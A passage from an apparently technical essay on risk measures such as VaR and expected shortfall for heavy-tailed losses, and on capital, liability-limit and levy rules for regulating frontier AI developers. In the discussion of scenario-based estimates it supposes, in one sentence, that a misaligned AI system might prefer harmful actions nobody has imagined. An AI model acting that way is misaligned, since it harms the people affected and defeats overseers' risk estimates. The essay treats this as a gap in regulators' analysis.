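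Consolidated capital helps only if the entity that owes the money can use it. A parent company may hold $56.2 billion and still let a subsidiary with $316 million fail, so the group must guarantee its subsidiaries' debts and the supervisor must be able to enforce the guarantee. Consolidation also does nothing about independent firms that reach the same split through contracts, since there is no group to consolidate.

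A rule about the contracts can address both cases. When parties are risk-averse, good risk sharing usually makes every share rise with the total loss, but quantile measures reward the opposite. Wang and Wei (2020), in *Characterizing optimal allocations in quantile-based risk sharing*, find that mutually exclusive losses are important in the optimal splits, and *Pairwise counter-monotonicity* (2023) reports that, for parties who all use VaR, shares that rise and fall together are never optimal. A supervisor could therefore refuse capital relief for any transfer under which a party pays less when the total loss gets worse. The separate VaRs would then add up to the VaR of the whole, and ten subsidiaries at 99.9% would again need $56.2 billion. Ordinary proportional reinsurance and layers with a fixed limit would pass the test.

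The weak point of this rule is deciding what counts as one loss. Ten regional insurers may each cover a catastrophe that has a 0.1% chance of striking their own region, and geography alone may make it very unlikely that two regions are struck together. Nobody has split a loss, yet each insurer's 99.9% VaR for the catastrophe is zero, and the chance that some region's victims go unpaid is close to 1%. A regulator who cares how often each firm fails can accept this, but one who cares how often victims go unpaid needs to set capital for all ten regions together.

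### Reporting more of the curve

Reporting several risk measures is another way to detect tail differences that a single quantile misses. Guégan and Tarrant (2018), in *Viewing Risk Measures as Information*, treat each reported measure as information about the loss distribution and show that a few measures can leave much of its shape undetermined. Three of their tails, with flat, rising and falling probabilities, share a 95% VaR of zero and a 95% ES of 10, but their largest possible losses are 20, 15 and 30. They also draw distributions that agree on five measures, but consider these unlikely to occur in practice. They recommend that banks report VaR and ES at 95% and 99%, together with the maximum loss.

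When the mean is infinite, three of these five figures are infinite, and only the two VaRs remain informative. Reporting several quantiles is then more useful. For a Pareto tail, the 99.9% VaR divided by the 99% VaR is 10^(1/α). This ratio is 3.2 for the lighter loss in the first table and 17.8 for the running example, so these two quantiles are enough to tell the losses apart.

A ladder of VaRs at increasing confidence levels also exposes simple splits of a loss among subsidiaries. Each subsidiary in the random draw has a 99.9% VaR of $316 million and a 99.99% VaR of $53.4 billion. A supervisor who saw both figures would not accept the first as a measure of the subsidiary's risk. To keep the excess out of the 99.99% VaR as well, the group would need 100 subsidiaries instead of ten, and ten times as many for each further nine in the confidence level.

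The whole exceedance curve goes further still, because the inequality behind the splitting result also helps the supervisor. For any thresholds x₁, …, xₙ,

P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x₁ + … + xₙ) ≤ P(X₁ > x₁) + … + P(Xₙ > xₙ).

A supervisor who has every entity's curve can therefore calculate an upper limit on the chance that the total loss exceeds any given amount, without knowing how the separate losses depend on each other. For the ten subsidiaries, with equal thresholds of $316 million, the limit on the chance of losing more than $3.16 billion is 1%, which is the true value. For larger losses, the limit is too high. With equal thresholds, it is 0.45% for a loss of more than $56.2 billion, when the true chance is 0.1%.

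This reply depends on the quality of the curve, but the curve's far end comes from a fitted model, and a firm that wants a low requirement has a reason to choose a model that ends early. Wang cites an account of a stress test at the British bank HBOS, from a 2013 UK parliamentary document. An outside adviser had estimated that a particular event would happen once in 100,000 years. The bank rejected this and submitted once in 10,000 years, and the event happened a year and a half later.

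Disclosing the full curve also does not by itself set a capital requirement. A supervisor still has to decide which losses on it a firm must be able to pay for.

### A higher level

Raising the level shrinks the part that the measure ignores, but the least total depends only on the number of entities multiplied by ε. Moving from 99.9% to 99.99% divides ε by ten, which a group can offset exactly by having ten times as many entities. At 99.99%, the group in the running example needs $56.2 billion with ten subsidiaries, but only $3.16 billion again with 100.

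RVaR behaves similarly. With an upper level of 99.99%, ten entities can cut the requirement by 63%, from $27.6 billion to $10.2 billion, compared with 81% at 99.9%. The higher level limits the reduction, but nobody can estimate the resulting requirement well.

If the regulator knows how many entities share a loss, it can divide ε by that number. Ten subsidiaries at 99.99% must then together hold at least the 99.9% VaR of the whole loss, however they split it. But the rule is very harsh on groups that don't try to exploit the measure. If each of the ten takes a tenth of the loss in the running example, each must hold a tenth of the 99.99% VaR, for a total of $1 trillion. Consolidation requires $56.2 billion however the loss is split, and is clearly better where the regulator can apply it.

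### Expected shortfall as a barrier

ES prevents the manoeuvre because it is subadditive. When the loss has an infinite mean, at least one subsidiary will have an infinite ES however the group divides the loss, and that subsidiary cannot meet the requirement. In the random draw, every subsidiary has an infinite ES. In the split by size, nine of the ten have a finite ES, but the one that pays above $56.2 billion does not.

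The rule therefore blocks the split by forbidding anyone to hold the loss, whether or not they are trying to avoid regulation. If the activity that causes the loss continues, the largest losses fall on someone outside the rule, such as the victims, the state or a firm under a different regime.

Wang notes that Solvency 2 uses VaR, while the Swiss Solvency Test, Switzerland's regime for insurers, uses ES. A group with a subsidiary under each regime needs only the one under VaR to turn an infinite requirement into a finite one. It could divide the loss in the running example like the two parties described earlier, one under 99.9% VaR and the other under 99.1% ES, who needed $10.9 billion in total.

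If a contract or a law limits the loss, ES works as intended. With a limit of $1 trillion, the 99% ES of the running example is $37 billion, and no split among entities that all use 99% ES can bring the total below that. Under 99.9% VaR, the same limited loss needs only $3.16 billion once ten entities share it. The protection from ES therefore depends on the limit being real and on every possible holder of the loss being under the same rule.

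## Which measures could serve a regulator of AI developers

Nobody appears to have published a loss distribution fitted to the damage from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so regulators have no estimated tail index to start from. The idea that AI losses could have an infinite mean rests on analogy, mostly with cyber losses, for which analysts have estimated tail indices of 0.6 to 0.85.

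The analogy is reasonable, since some AI disasters would be cyber disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs that the tail is getting heavier. The worst incidents have gone from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause correlated losses at thousands of firms. Correlation alone does not make the mean infinite, though. If a faulty model costs each of 100,000 customers at most $1 million, the total cannot exceed $100 billion. For the mean to be infinite, the chance of a loss above a given size would have to fall no faster than the size grows, and only a long record of event sizes could show that.

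Insurers do not have such a record. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, but they used insurers' public statements, which contain no loss amounts. Any record would also become outdated quickly, because the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, as Trout and colleagues note. They expect actuarial models to lag behind.

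### What the proposals measure

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for dealing with this lack of data. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe that has not happened, and underwriters who had no part in writing it estimate its probability and cost. The agency adds the result to a running estimate of total risk, then starts on the next story. The US terrorism insurance programme similarly asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta.

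The running estimate is the sum of frequency times average loss over all the scenarios, and it comes with a variance. Carpenter and colleagues assume that each kind of loss has a finite mean and that a moment-generating function yields its other moments. This excludes losses with an infinite mean. It also excludes every other Pareto loss, because each has some infinite moment. With a tail index of 2, for example, the variance is infinite. The framework therefore cannot handle power laws, although they write that it can handle distributions with massive extremes.

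We can still use their procedure without the assumption, since a list of scenarios gives an exceedance curve. Suppose underwriters have assessed three scenarios, at most one of which can happen in a year.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Contribution to the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 2% | $20 million |
| $20 billion | 0.5% | $100 million |
| $200 billion | 0.05% | $100 million |

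The expected loss is $220 million a year, the 99.5% VaR is $20 billion, and the 99% ES is also about $20 billion. If underwriters then add a hypothetical $10 trillion catastrophe with a probability of 0.01%, the expected loss rises to $1.22 billion and the ES to $120 billion, while the VaR stays at $20 billion.

The list of scenarios always has a finite mean, just as a finite sample does. But if the true tail had an index of 0.8, each extension of the list to scenarios ten times rarer would add 1.78 times as much to the expected loss as the previous extension. The estimate converges only if the underwriters' probabilities fall faster than the imagined losses grow. Carpenter and colleagues separate the storytellers from the underwriters partly so that someone can assign a very low probability to an alarming story. They also concede that a misaligned AI system might prefer harmful actions that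 nobody has imagined, in which case the list would be least complete for the scenarios that matter most.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the Basel framework to models that developers use internally. His main figure has a name that recalls value at risk, Effective Compute-at-Risk, but it is the product of three factors:

training compute × autonomy × reach.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the industry's most autonomous and most widely deployed systems. In Mehta's worked example, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, and multiplying the three gives 3.15 × 10²⁵ weighted operations. Because the developer has disclosed only part of the model's access to tools, the rule uses the upper ends of the ranges for both scores. This raises the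 figure to 6.4 × 10²⁵ and puts the model in the strictest tier.

The result contains neither a probability nor an amount of money, so it is not a quantile of any loss. The buffers it triggers are controls such as network isolation, a halt to wider deployment and an independent evaluation, not capital. Two other scores, for the amount of adversarial testing and the stability of the model's safe behaviour, can also tighten these controls. The result could be used to sort models into tiers, but it is a poor guide to the size of losses, because there is no evidence that twice the weighted compute means twice the damage. Another weakness is that the scale is relative, so a model's score falls when a competitor releases a more autonomous one, even though the model itself is no safer. Mehta acknowledges that the ratios and tiers could give false assurance, and he wants pilot exercises to test them.

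An informal proposal for a bank-style reserve bases the reserve on revenue instead. Its illustrative percentages would have a developer set aside 1% to 3% of what it earns from selling model output if the model is narrow and formally verified, and 20% to 35% or more if the model is highly capable and nobody can verify its reasoning. A developer with $20 billion of such revenue would hold $4 billion to $7 billion in the top tier. If its yearly loss followed the running example, the chance of the loss exceeding the reserve would be 0.83% with $4 billion and 0.53% with $7 billion. A start-up with the same model and a hundredth of the revenue would hold a hundredth of the reserve.

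Other proposals start from liability law. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues for compulsory insurance of frontier developers against catastrophic accidents, combined with liability that does not depend on fault or that falls on the developer alone. Under a related proposal, modelled on nuclear power, developers would pay for any catastrophe their models caused, up to a legal limit, and would have to carry insurance for it. A legislature can set this limit without a loss distribution, which is needed only to price the insurance or decide how much capital should back it.

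### The rules for banks and insurers

Financial regulators use different measures. Solvency II requires European insurers to cover the 99.5% VaR of their losses over a year, and the Swiss Solvency Test uses the 99% ES over the same period. Basel's current standard for market risk, the risk that traded assets lose value, uses a 97.5% ES, which replaced the 99% VaR. For normally distributed losses the two Basel measures are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. But for a Pareto loss with a minimum of $10 million and a tail index of 1.1, the 97.5% ES is $3.1 billion and the 99% VaR is $660 million.

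The next table applies the three rules to Pareto losses with that minimum. In the last column, a contract or law limits the loss to $56.2 billion.

| Rule | Tail index 2 | Tail index 0.8 | Tail index 0.8, limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency 2, 99.5% VaR | $141 million | $7.52 billion | $7.52 billion |
| Basel market risk, 97.5% ES | $126 million | infinite | $7.2 billion |
| Swiss Solvency Test, 99% ES | $200 million | infinite | $15.5 billion |

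The choice of rule changes the requirement by a factor of at most 1.6 for the lighter tail. For the heavier tail, whether two of the rules give any requirement depends on the limit.

The Swiss test shows that a regulator can use ES for such tails. Its default tail index for some aircraft cover is 1, at which an unlimited Pareto loss has an infinite mean. An ES calculated from that tail can be finite only if the modelled loss is capped, and an insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit. For a Pareto loss with a minimum of $10 million and an index of 1, the 99% VaR is $1 billion. A $2 billion policy limit gives a 99% ES of $1.69 billion, and each further doubling of the limit adds $693 million. The requirement depends on the limit, which the supervisor can read in the contract.

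A default tail index is also useful to a regulator of AI, which can prescribe one when firms have too little data to estimate their own.

### Coherent in two senses

In risk theory, a measure is coherent if it satisfies the four axioms, but a measure can be coherent in the ordinary sense of consistent without satisfying all of them. VaR is not subadditive, yet if one loss is more likely than another to exceed every threshold, VaR never ranks it as less risky.

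A regulator of AI developers first needs ordinary consistency. Equal exposures should carry equal requirements, and a firm should never be able to lower its requirement by making its possible losses worse. The axioms guarantee the second condition when the mean is finite. A subadditive measure extended to infinite-mean losses can violate it, and Balbás and colleagues constructed one that does.

### Quantiles as limits on probability

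The 99.9% VaR of a loss is at most $10 billion exactly when the chance of losing more than $10 billion is at most 0.1%. VaR can therefore serve as a capital rule or as a limit on an activity. In the running example, the chance of losing more than $10 billion in a year is 0.4%. Under a capital rule at 99.9%, the developer may continue if it holds $56.2 billion in capital. Under a $10 billion limit on the 99.9% VaR, it must cut that chance to 0.1% or stop.

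The limit seems to fit AI better, because the main aim is to prevent large losses and no developer could easily hold $56.2 billion in reserve. It also focuses the argument on the right question, which is whether the developer's safeguards make the event that rare.

A limit on the probability of exceeding one loss threshold doesn't restrict how large the losses above it can be, so a regulator would probably want limits at several thresholds. Suppose a rule allows a 1% chance a year of losing more than $1 billion, 0.1% for $10 billion, 0.01% for $100 billion, and so on. A developer whose losses exactly meet the limit at every size has an expected loss of $23 million a year from each tenfold range of losses. There are infinitely many such ranges, so its mean loss is infinite. To rule this out, the permitted probability has to fall faster than the loss grows, for example by a factor of 20 for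 each tenfold increase. The rule places no further limit on losses above its highest threshold, which is a reason to set that threshold very high.

Supervisors cannot check such limits by waiting for accidents, because a 0.1% yearly chance would take centuries to test, so they have to examine the developer's reasons for its figure. Trout and colleagues want insurers to use evaluation scores as a substitute for claims data, since repeated tests show how often a system fails. These scores help estimate the frequency of failures, but they are much less useful for estimating how large the damage would be when a failure leads to an accident, and the size of the worst accidents determines the tail index.

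Median shortfall is a VaR at a higher level and shares these strengths and weaknesses. RVaR improves on it by counting the sizes of losses up to a chosen level, but nothing about AI accidents suggests what that level should be. Under either measure, a company can lower its total reported risk by splitting losses among entities, unless the supervisor applies the measure to the whole group. The group is hard to define for AI because one company may train a model, another may adapt it and a third may run it, and each could report a small share of the same catastrophe.

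### Expected shortfall up to a liability limit

A legal limit on liability supplies an upper end that RVaR lacks. If the law stops a developer's liability at an amount L, its loss has a finite mean, and ES regains the properties that led regulators to adopt it. For a Pareto loss with a tail index α below 1, where v is the VaR at the chosen level and L is larger than v, the ES of the loss up to the limit is

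v × [(L/v)^(1−α) − α] / (1 − α).

In the running example at 99%, v is $3.16 billion. With a limit of $56.2 billion, the formula gives $15.5 billion.

This measure is less sensitive to the tail index than the alternatives. In the table, only the index changes, while the minimum stays at $10 million and the limit at $56.2 billion. Median shortfall is at 99%, and RVaR covers the range from 99% to 99.9%.

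| Tail index | 99% VaR | Median shortfall | RVaR | 99% ES up to the limit | 99% ES without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $7.2 billion | $19.4 billion | $31.4 billion | $27.7 billion | infinite |
| 0.8 | $3.16 billion | $7.52 billion | $10.9 billion | $15.5 billion | infinite |
| 0.9 | $1.67 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.9 billion | $8.7 billion | infinite |
| 1.1 | $0.66 billion | $1.24 billion | $1.52 billion | $3.0 billion | $7.2 billion |

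From the bottom row to the top, RVaR grows by a factor of 21, VaR by a factor of 11 and ES up to the limit by a factor of nine. The limit is set by law, so it is the same in every row, while the quantiles at the top of the RVaR range change with the index. These figures are exact for an assumed curve, and estimates from data would vary more.

The measure also rewards safety. Suppose the regulator prescribes an index of 0.8 and the developer has to justify only its yearly chance of causing a loss above $1 billion, which is 2.5% in the running example. If better safeguards halve that chance, the requirement falls from $15.5 billion to $8.7 billion. The regulator and the developer would then argue about only one probability, for a size of event that both can describe. When banks manipulated the models behind their risk-weighted assets, the Basel Committee responded with a floor at 72.5% of the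 figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes a similar floor for his compute measure. To limit manipulation, a regulator could also set a minimum for the probability of a $1 billion loss, by class of model.

### Who pays above the limit

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurance markets could bear a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions of dollars, with strain, and that larger ones are almost impossible to insure privately. By that estimate, a $56.2 billion limit would be too large for private cover. The estimate does not measure how likely such losses are. In the running example, a $30 billion limit gives a 99% ES of $12.1 billion, and the loss exceeds the limit in about one year in 600. The market is still far from offering that much cover. Trout and colleagues think that AI-specific cover could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data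 and standards.

Leung and colleagues' six criteria of insurability include a bounded maximum loss and independence between losses. A limit bounds the maximum loss but doesn't make losses independent. Leung and colleagues consider this dependence the new difficulty with AI, because one faulty model can cause claims at many insured companies at once.

Trout and colleagues recommend the US Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power as the precedent. Under the act, insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government stands behind the rest. If a frontier developer's yearly loss followed the running example, these layers would divide it as follows.

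| Layer | Chance that the loss reaches it | Expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers, up to $500 million | certain | $69 million |
| Industry, up to $13.5 billion | 4.4% | $102 million |
| State, with a $1 trillion ceiling on the loss | 0.31% | $289 million |
| State, with a $100 trillion ceiling | 0.31% | $1.04 billion |
| State, with no ceiling | 0.31% | infinite |

The insurers and the industry can price their shares, but the state cannot price its own because its expected payment depends on a ceiling that nobody can observe. Trout and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson system has earned the government a modest net revenue, but this is little evidence of what the top layer costs. If the state's layer has a 0.31% chance of a claim each year, there is an 83% chance of no claims in sixty years.

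A limit therefore moves the infinite mean from the developer to the state. The state may be the right place for it, since it would probably have to help after a catastrophe anyway, and by agreeing in advance it can demand safety standards and premiums in return. The danger is that developers will take less care to prevent losses beyond the limit. How much less depends on what they could pay without a limit. A company with $20 billion in assets can lose no more than that, whatever the law provides, so a limit weakens its incentives if it is below that amount but hardly affects them if it is above.

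Insurance has a similar effect. Trout argues that more cover makes developers more tempted to be careless, and that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs this temptation. He expects the monitoring to do so for catastrophic accidents if a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it insures, covers a few large companies. He works for an AI insurance company, which may benefit from compulsory cover, though it did not fund the article. His proposed mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers wholly owned by the company they insure. This would also help prevent splitting, because a developer could otherwise move its loss into a captive.

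A mutual would diversify risk less than one might expect. If five developers each faced an independent loss like the running example, limited to $56.2 billion, pooling would lower the ES but raise the 99% VaR, as with the capped losses discussed earlier. Independence is also doubtful, since Mehta notes that one weakness could affect several laboratories through links such as shared training data, cloud providers and software tools. The stronger reasons for a mutual, which Trout and colleagues emphasise, are that members monitor one another and pay jointly for safety research.

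Under this design, the liability limit should apply to each event and each group of companies. Otherwise, a developer could multiply its limits by running models through many subsidiaries. Capital equal to the ES also doesn't cover the whole liability. With $15.5 billion in capital and a $56.2 billion limit, there is a 0.18% chance each year that the loss falls between the two. Victims would then depend on the developer's other assets unless insurance or an industry fund covered the gap.

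### Refusal, and levies without a distribution

A regulator could instead apply ES without any limit and refuse permission when the value is infinite. Refusal makes sense for some harms. Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction, and capital is pointless against an event that leaves nobody to compensate. But the estimated tail index is a poor basis for refusal, because a regulator relying on it would forbid a harmless tool with a fitted index of 0.95 and permit a dangerous one with an index of 1.05. Carpenter and colleagues call it naive to decide whether AI is worth its risks from one scenario with an infinite or enormous assumed loss. A regulator that wants to prohibit a capability should name it and say how it will test for it.

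Other rules don't require a loss distribution. A levy could charge developers in proportion to their revenue, training compute or Mehta's weighted compute, and the money would go into a compensation fund. Auditors can verify revenue quickly, and a developer can't reduce a proportional levy by splitting into ten companies, because together they would owe the same amount. If the rate rises with size, splitting would reduce the levy, so it has to apply to whole corporate groups. A 1% levy on $100 billion of annual industry revenue would take 13 years to raise $13 billion, the size of the nuclear industry's layer. Nuclear operators avoid this delay by paying most of their share only after an accident, but that works only if the companies are still solvent then.

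The rate remains a political choice. An economist would set the levy equal to the expected harm, which is infinite when losses have an infinite mean. A similar problem affects a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, described by Trout and colleagues, to expand punitive damages after a near miss so that the developer pays for the catastrophe it risked. The court would need the expected loss at the time of the decision, which for a heavy tail depends on an unobservable ceiling on losses. Courts could apply the idea more easily if a statute capped the loss they may count.

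A flat levy also gives developers no reason to be careful, since a safe company pays as much as a reckless one with the same revenue. Discounts for passing independent tests would partly correct this if the tests are hard to game.

The table summarises how the candidates compare.

| Rule | Finite? | What the regulator must know | How to check it | Splitting | Extreme losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
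| VaR or a limit on probability | always | one point on the curve | exceedances, over centuries | works unless the rule covers the group | ignored above the threshold |
| Median shortfall | always | one point further out | as for VaR, but slower | as for VaR | ignored above a higher threshold |
| RVaR | always | the curve up to the upper level | joint scores, slowly | as for VaR | counted up to the upper level |
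| ES up to a liability limit | always | the curve up to the limit | the limit exactly, the curve slowly | no gain if all holders face the same rule | counted up to the limit, then left to the state |
| ES without a limit, as a refusal | only if the mean is | whether the index is above 1 | hardly possible | blocked within the rule | all treated alike |
| Levy on revenue or compute | always | no part of the curve | ordinary audits | no gain if proportional | ignored |

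For compensation, ES up to a liability limit seems the best of these measures. It is the only one that reflects the size of large losses, stays finite and is hard to lower by splitting up the risk, and its upper limit is public. A prescribed tail index would make up for the missing data until real data exist. The measure requires a legislature to openly accept the losses above the limit. If the legislature won't, a limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold is the least misleading substitute, because it implies nothing about the size of losses above that threshold.

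### Harms without a price

All the money measures depend on what counts as a loss. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks of 11 September 2001 at about $150 billion in today's money, including $14 billion for lost lives and $42 billion for destroyed property. The rest is mostly economic activity that stopped because people were afraid. They think an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output. A liability rule would probably count only the direct damage, and a regulator who cares about the whole economy would use a very different curve for the same events.

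The regulator must also decide how to value deaths, because no market sets a price for them. The figure for September 2001 comes to less than $5 million per victim. If an accident kills 10,000 people and each death is valued at $1 million, the loss is $10 billion, and a developer with a $56.2 billion limit owes all of it. At $10 million per death, the loss is $100 billion, and the state owes $43.8 billion. When deaths are the only loss, VaR, RVaR and ES are all proportional to the value per death, so that value affects the requirement as strongly as the choice of measure does.

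Valuing harm in dollars breaks down for the most extreme losses. Eight billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. The world's money is finite, which limits what a developer can pay but not the harm it can do. The same is true of harms with no agreed price, such as the loss of human control over AI systems or of a country's ability to govern itself.

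For these harms a regulator can apply quantiles to the number of deaths, without putting a price on a life. A rule can require that the yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,000 deaths stay below 1 in 100,000, and set a much lower limit for a million deaths. The quantiles stay finite however heavy the tail is. The rule does not compensate anyone, so it should be used alongside the liability limit. Its main weakness is that someone outside the developer has to judge whether a claimed probability of 1 in 100,000 is credible.
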